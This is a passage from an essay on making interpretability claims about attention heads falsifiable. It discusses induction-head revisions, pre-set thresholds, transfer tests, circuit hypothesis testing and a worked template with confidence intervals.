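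Redwood was right about the mechanism in its model, and Olah was right that the results left the heads' function intact. The two sides could disagree about whether the results refuted or refined "the induction-head claim" because the phrase could refer to a claim about either the mechanism or the function.

### Questions to ask of a revision

These cases suggest asking whether a revised claim predicted something new that someone then checked, whether it rules out as much as the claim it replaces, and whether its exceptions follow from an explanation or are merely listed. The answers differ among the revisions of the induction hypothesis.

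| Revision | New prediction, checked? | Rules out as much as before? | Derived or listed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer matches | Yes, in other models | No, it allows more sources of information | Derived from a mechanism suggested in 2021 |
| Four heads run normally | No | No, it says little about what they do | Neither |
| Copy-matching heads treated as attending to the current token | Yes, the query score barely changed | Yes, it rules out more | Derived from what first-layer heads can read |
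| Atypical positions | No | Slightly less | Listed |

The corrected diagram and the results for head 5.1 are checks on longer matches in other models, by other researchers. They make this revision much more convincing than the 14 points it added in Redwood's model would alone.

A revision that gets a "no" can still be useful. Letting four heads run normally showed where the missing information was and led to the explanation in revision 4. Even a list of exceptions can stop other people from relying on a false claim. But it is a mistake to present such a revision as a better explanation when it only records where the old one fails.

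Researchers can also keep the original claim narrow and add a second mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) points out that copying token by token can't easily explain translation, because a phrase and its translation often differ in length. In its example, the French for "potatoes" is four tokens and the English word is two. A definition of "induction" broad enough to cover any reuse of earlier meaning would rule out very little.

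*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* proposes instead that models copy by two routes, one of which is token-level induction heads. The idea comes from research on human reading. People with deep dyslexia may read "canary" aloud as "parrot", which is the wrong word but has roughly the right meaning, while people with surface dyslexia can read only by sounding words out. If language models are similar, disabling the token-level heads should damage exact copying much more than translation, and disabling the other route should do the reverse. The single-route account gives no reason to expect this pattern, so adding the second route makes the theory easier to refute, as Popper's rule requires.

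## How to state a prediction about a head that could fail

The Redwood researchers and Olah disagreed over a score of 35 percent partly because nobody had said beforehand what score would count against the induction account. The "previous-token" label on head 2.6 in Pythia-160M had a similar problem. Haklay and colleagues measured 42 percent, which would fail any threshold above half, but the label came with no threshold and no list of the texts it was meant to cover. Someone then has to choose a standard after seeing the result, when everyone knows which side each choice favours.

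### The demand for claims that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) complained that interpretability relied too heavily on intuition, and that this had sometimes produced "illusory progress". They had in mind images that highlight the parts of an input that seem important to a decision, and studies of what single neurons respond to. Such work can make a network feel more understandable without producing a claim that could turn out to be false. They asked researchers to use intuitions to form hypotheses and then test those hypotheses. They also graded hypotheses from very weak to strong, and the strong ones included a rival explanation.

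For an attention head H, a scale of this kind might run as follows:

1. H is involved in repetition.
2. H attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one.
3. H does this at 90 percent or more of the repeated tokens in web text.
4. H does this at 90 percent or more of them, and still does it when an experimenter replaces the token that followed with an implausible one.

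Almost any result fits the first statement. The second can have exceptions, but it doesn't specify how many would count against it. A count can contradict the third. The fourth also distinguishes induction from copying whatever word would plausibly come next, which the third doesn't do, however precise its number.

Lee, Liu and colleagues renewed the demand six years later in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). They want to use interpretability to evaluate models, for example to catch a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason. They argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive to serve this purpose. To be falsifiable, a claim about a component needs a component that stays the same from one context to another, interventions with predictable effects, and criteria for success or failure. They think many current claims lack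 some of these.

Their main example is a neuron in a translation model that makes the output masculine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession, or it might detect men, in which case it isn't. Telling the two readings apart requires an input unlike the training data on which they make different predictions, such as a sentence about a male nurse. The choice between induction and plausible continuation is the same kind of problem.

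Lee and colleagues also rate four families of method against their three standards, and find that no family meets all three and that attention meets none. Rating methods this way seems a mistake, since only claims can be falsified. Someone who prints an attention plot and calls it an explanation has made no prediction that could fail. But the prediction that a head will attend to certain positions in a random string also relies on attention, and it is false of many heads.

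### Bars fixed before the analysis

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set numerical thresholds in advance for a complete explanation of a transformer with two layers and about 104,000 parameters. The model reads strings of three kinds of bracket and outputs, at each position, the current token, the nesting depth and whether the string is valid so far. The explanation is a specification, a second model in which every part has a stated role. McCann compared the specification with the trained model in four ways.

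| What McCann compared | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities, by KL divergence | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 |
| Weights, by largest mean squared difference after alignment | Below 0.001 | 0 |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching a component, by correlation | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablating a component, by correlation | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 |

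The explanation missed the first bar by a factor of 1.74. McCann argues for fixing bars early because a claim that misses one "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The paper accordingly reports a near miss and traces most of it to the nesting depth, where the model is uncertain between neighbouring values. To show how serious the miss was, McCann damaged the part of the model that reports depth and scored the result as a decoy. Its divergence was 0.226, about a thousand times that of the real model. The comparison is useful because readers can't interpret a bar of 0.0001 without knowing what a bad explanation would score.

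McCann acknowledges that the three passes are not evidence for the explanation. The original plan was to write the specification as a program and compile it into weights. McCann instead used the trained model with its parts labelled, so the weights could not differ from the trained model's. The planned method of predicting patching effects also did badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five trained copies of the model. Its replacement is mathematically guaranteed to give the same answer, apart from rounding, as the ablation it is meant to predict.

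The thresholds therefore stayed fixed while the comparisons behind them changed, and any result would have met three of them. Researchers who want a fixed threshold to protect them also have to fix the measure and the thing they are comparing. They should also ask what result would fail to meet the threshold.

For a real test, McCann used the specification to predict component effects in four more copies of the model, trained from different starting weights. The correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69. These failures led to the paper's main finding, that separately trained models seem to compute the same function in internal coordinates rotated relative to one another. Under a vaguer standard, 0.69 might have counted as partial agreement.

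### Exploring first and testing afterwards

Researchers doing exploratory work can fairly object that they can't set a threshold for a claim they haven't thought of yet. Luger and colleagues found same-set suppression by writing odd sentences and looking at where a head attended, and nobody could have set a threshold for that behaviour before noticing it.

The usual approach is to explore on one set of inputs, write the claim down, and test it on another set. Setting data aside for the test is easier in interpretability than in most sciences. A medical researcher who sets aside half the patients has only half the data left to explore, but someone studying a language model can nearly always find another thousand documents.

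The separation matters because exploring usually involves choosing among heads. Suppose a model has 144 heads, each of which attends to the predicted token 80 percent of the time, and a researcher scores them all at the same 50 positions. If their errors are independent, the best head will probably get at least 46 right, or 92 percent. It would pass a 90 percent threshold by luck, then score about 80 percent on new texts.

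The researcher should set aside whole documents for the second set, because two positions in one document often share a topic, a name or a quirk of layout. The claim has to be final before anyone looks at the second set. If the claim fails and the researcher repairs it, the repaired claim needs a third set, because the researcher used the second to make the repair.

A held-out set drawn from the same source can only show that the claim holds for that kind of text. If the claim was based on sentences about cities and countries from one template, more sentences from that template will give the same result, so a broader claim needs to be tested on a broader range of text.

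Some findings don't need a pass threshold. "This head sometimes attends from the end of a year to its first digit" is an existence claim, and one clear example with an effect on the output establishes it. Researchers can publish such findings as observations, but problems start when they turn an existence claim into a general label for the head.

### Four kinds of evidence and what each supports

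A claim can have a good bar and still go beyond its evidence. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, took heads that looked like strong candidates for a computational role and put them through four tests. The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, and the prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. The tests ask different things:

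- **Necessity:** does removing the head damage the model's answers on one kind of prompt more than on the others?
- **Decodability:** can a simple classifier tell from the head's output what the prompt is asking for?
- **Same-prompt repair:** after the head has been zeroed, does putting its original output back restore the answer, and at which positions?
- **Cross-prompt transfer:** does moving the head's output into another prompt make the model carry out the first prompt's computation there?

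Qwen was tested on clock-time prompts, which are questions about what time it is some hours before or after a given time. Zeroing the five most selective heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which cuts the probability to less than a sixth of its original value. The largest drop for any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats. A classifier could identify the kind of prompt from such sets of heads in Qwen with an accuracy between 0.77 and 0.91.

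Quirke then studied the leading head, 0.0, by itself. Restoring its output while the model read the question repaired 82% of the damage, compared with only 6% while the model produced the answer. So the head seems to matter for processing the question. One possible interpretation is that it signals to the rest of the model whether to add or subtract.

The transfer test didn't support that. Quirke took the head's output from an addition prompt and inserted it into a matching subtraction prompt. The answer to the addition prompt rose by 1.209 nats, making it more than three times as likely. In the control, the inserted output came from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target, and that prompt's answer rose even more, by 1.338 nats. The patch made the source prompt's answer more likely whether or not the operation changed, and it also made other times in the same format more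 likely. So it had moved general information about the source prompt and nothing specific to addition.

Other heads also repaired damage but failed the transfer test, usually with a smaller effect on the answer. Head 25.12 in Mistral repaired all the damage on date prompts but changed the answer's log-probability by only 0.001 when moved. In Llama, a head repaired 0.95 of the damage on comparisons, but moving it pushed the answer slightly in the wrong direction. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that acted while the model processed the question, and none passed the transfer test.

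Each of the first three results supports a limited claim. Ablation shows that the head matters for the behaviour the experimenter measured, and even this depends on the measure. Qwen's head 23.12 looked specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probabilities, but judged by the number of answers that became wrong, ablating it did about as much damage to other prompts, mainly those about times, as to arithmetic.

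Decodability is even weaker evidence. In an appendix check, randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds of prompt at least as well as the selected heads, so a high classification score was no reason to single out a head. A researcher who scored only the selected heads would have missed this.

Quirke also acknowledges that coverage was limited. Of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of prompt, only about eight received the full transfer test with its controls, though these include every model and every kind of prompt. Most of the transfer results lack confidence intervals, and each kind of prompt had only 25 items.

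### What a failed transfer can show

A failed transfer might mean that the head carries no portable instruction, or that the method can't detect one. A positive control, a case where the effect is known to exist, helps show which is true, and Quirke ran two such controls.

The first used a direction in Qwen's running state that represents a task. Quirke added it to prompts that left the task unstated, and the success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. It had no effect on prompts with an explicit instruction to do the opposite. The method can therefore supply a missing instruction, but this control gives no evidence that it can override an existing one, as the transfer tests on heads required.

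Quirke trained three copies of a two-layer transformer to add and subtract. One copy developed a compact internal representation of the operation, and changing that representation made the model switch operations 94 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the strongest random change of the same size. So overriding the model's choice of operation is possible in principle. But the representation was in the model's running state, not in a head's output, the model was tiny, and the other two copies never formed a strong representation of this kind. Quirke treats those two as inconclusive, not as failures of the method.

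The controls support only the conclusion that, in the combinations Quirke tested, the heads' outputs did not carry the computation into another prompt. This doesn't show that no head carries one, and it is even weaker evidence about other parts of the model. When a prompt asks for subtraction, that instruction probably reaches many components, and replacing one head's output may not outweigh them. A failed transfer therefore refutes "this head's output is enough to make the model add", but not "this head helps the model to add". Huang and colleagues did transfer a name's position between prompts, but they patched the running state instead of a single head.

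Quirke's last experiment shows how to report a null result well. Qwen had to compute expressions such as (a + b) × c, and Quirke tried to switch the inner operation by adding a direction to the running state. Before running the experiment, Quirke fixed several validity checks and set 30 percent as the size of effect to look for. In 32 trials each way, Qwen never gave the answer for the switched operation.

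Zero out of 32 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. An exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval takes as its upper limit the largest rate at which so low a count would still be reasonably likely. With 95 percent confidence, that is the rate $p$ for which

$$(1-p)^{32} = 0.025, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/32} \approx 0.109.$$

The upper limit is well below 0.30, so the experiment rules out an effect as large as the one Quirke set out to find, but not a rate of 5 percent. The change hardly disturbed the model's output in one of the two directions, and Quirke notes that the null result in that direction is weaker than the other. An attempt to repeat the experiment in Llama failed its checks before any intervention took place. Quirke counts that attempt as no evidence either way, although it would have been easy to present Llama as a second model in which nothing transferred.

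### Which side has to prove its case

Statistical tests can favour a claim or its critics, depending on which of them has to produce the evidence. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made an early attempt to put circuits through formal tests. They began with three ideals:

- **Equivalence.** The isolated circuit should do as well as the whole model, so on a random input each should be equally likely to score higher. The test tolerates a departure of 10 percentage points from even odds.
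- **Independence.** With the circuit removed, the rest of the model should know nothing about the task. Its scores should be statistically unrelated to the whole model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every connection should matter. Removing one should change the score more than removing a random connection that the experimenters had added to the circuit.

Shi and colleagues tried these tests on two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and four that they had discovered. The built-in circuits passed every test. The induction circuit, from a small transformer, passed independence and minimality but failed equivalence. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI circuit and the circuit for comparing years, both in GPT-2 small, passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the year-comparison circuit without making it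 less faithful to the model.

A circuit that fails these tests can still be useful. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. The ideals are very strict, and a useful account of a mechanism may well leave out a little of what the model does.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all three tests start from the assumption that the circuit meets the ideal and reject it only if the data show otherwise. (A caption in the paper gives a tick the opposite meaning, but the text is clear.) A bad circuit would also pass if it were tested on few enough examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often this would happen for equivalence and independence. Their result for the induction circuit is best read as two tests finding no departure from the ideal.

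It is safer to put the burden of proof on the claim about a head. The researcher states a minimum rate, and the claim passes only if the whole confidence interval lies above that rate. A small sample then makes the claim harder to establish, so its supporters have a reason to collect more data.

### A template, filled in for an induction head

A researcher can state most claims about heads by filling in ten entries before the test. The example below uses an imaginary head H and invented numbers.

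| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and head | Head H in one saved version of a named model |
| Scope | English web pages that nobody used while forming the claim |
| Trigger | The current token has occurred exactly once before on the page |
| Operation and measure | The token after the earlier occurrence gets at least 0.3 of H's attention, and more than any other token except the first. H's output also raises that token's score. This happens at 90 percent or more of trigger positions |
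| Behaviour when the trigger is absent | H puts at least 0.8 of its attention on the first token at 90 percent or more of such positions |
| Share of the effect | Trigger positions account for at least half of the rise in loss when H's output is resampled throughout the text |
| Rival, and an input where the two differ | H copies plausible continuations. In 100 altered pages, the token after the earlier occurrence changes places with an unrelated token |
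| Controls | The same scores for 20 random heads in H's layer, and a scoring script that recognises an artificial pattern of perfect induction |
| Result that refutes | An interval wholly below 90 percent with misses of every kind, or attention that follows the plausible token in at least 80 of the 100 altered pages |
| Result that only narrows | Misses confined to one recognisable kind of token |

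Several entries address problems that have already come up in practice. The measure accounts for the first token because many heads put much of their attention there. Haklay and colleagues gave their automated researcher attention patterns with that token left out and the other weights rescaled, which can make a very faint preference look large. The minimum of 0.3 prevents that here. The random heads are included because of what Quirke found about decodability. If random heads also scored 80 percent, a high score for H would show little about H.

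The altered pages distinguish an induction head from a head that copies plausible continuations. In the Dursley passage, for instance, the researcher could swap the first "ley" with "table" from elsewhere in the text. At the second "urs", an induction head should then attend to "table", while a head that copies plausible continuations should attend to "ley" in its new place. The researcher predicts that H will attend where an induction head should in at least 80 of the 100 pages.

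For the main test, the researcher takes 200 trigger positions, each from a different page so that they are roughly independent. If $k$ of them are hits and $X$ is the number of hits in 200 trials at a given rate, the exact 95 percent interval runs from $p_{\text{low}}$ to $p_{\text{high}}$, where

$$P(X \ge k \mid p_{\text{low}}) = 0.025 \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(X \le k \mid p_{\text{high}}) = 0.025.$$

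The researcher can work out which results would pass or fail the claim before seeing any data. The claim passes with 189 hits or more, where the interval lies wholly above 90 percent, and fails with 170 or fewer, where it lies wholly below. Anything from 171 to 188 is undecided, including 180, which is exactly 90 percent.

The researcher also prepares 100 strings of random tokens, each with one repeated token. These strings are unlike web pages and unlike almost anything in the model's training text, so they are outside the claim's scope. The researcher scores them separately to see whether the claim could extend beyond web pages, and this score doesn't affect the one for web pages.

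Five results show how the verdicts differ.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 194 of 200 hits on web pages, 93 of 100 altered pages favour induction, 97 of 100 hits on random strings | The claim passes, and there is good reason to propose a wider one |
| 194 of 200 and 93 of 100 as before, but 38 of 100 hits on random strings | The claim passes. A claim about all text would be too broad |
| 194 of 200 hits, but H follows the plausible token in 91 of 100 altered pages | Refuted, since H was probably never doing induction |
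| 124 of 200 hits, with 70 of the 76 misses at punctuation marks | Too broad |
| 12 of 200 hits, but the script also finds no hits in the artificial pattern | Untested |

The first three results have the same main score, with an interval from about 94 to 99 percent. The third still refutes the claim, because the rival account predicted the same hits and also correctly predicted the results on the altered pages, where the two accounts made different predictions. Without those pages, the test would have looked like a success for the claim.

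In the fourth result, the interval runs from 55 to 69 percent, so the claim is false as stated. The misses suggest a narrower claim about words, but the researcher found that pattern in these 200 positions and needs new pages to test it. If the misses had been spread over names, verbs and everything else, the researcher would have had no narrower claim to propose, and the verdict would have been "refuted".

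The fifth case has by far the lowest score, but it isn't evidence about H. A script that finds no induction in a perfect example is probably reading the wrong position, perhaps the earlier occurrence itself instead of the token after it. The researcher should correct the script and run it again. Because the check was listed beforehand, setting this result aside isn't an excuse invented to save the claim. The check also means that a supporter who learns of a failure in the fourth case can't simply blame the script, because it passed.

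The entries on the absent trigger and the share of the effect are judged separately. Suppose H passes the main test, but trigger positions account for only 30 percent of the rise in loss. H still does induction when a token recurs, but the claim that induction is most of what it does has failed. If the other 70 percent turns out to be unrelated to induction, the label is incomplete.

Because the undecided range is wide, a head whose true rate is 95 percent would reach the 189 hits needed to pass only about 70 percent of the time. With 500 positions, it would pass about 99 percent of the time. The researcher should do this calculation before the test and choose the sample size accordingly. Adding pages after an undecided result, and stopping as soon as the interval is above the threshold, gives a false claim repeated chances to pass.

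The template's 90 percent threshold can be changed to suit the purpose of the claim. Someone who wants to find the heads involved in a task might accept 60 percent, while someone who plans to predict the model's behaviour from the label might need 99 percent. A researcher can also set the threshold low enough to guarantee success, but readers will see the threshold in the claim. Few of them would mistake "H does induction at more than 20 percent of repeated tokens" for a description of what the head normally does, even if it is true.
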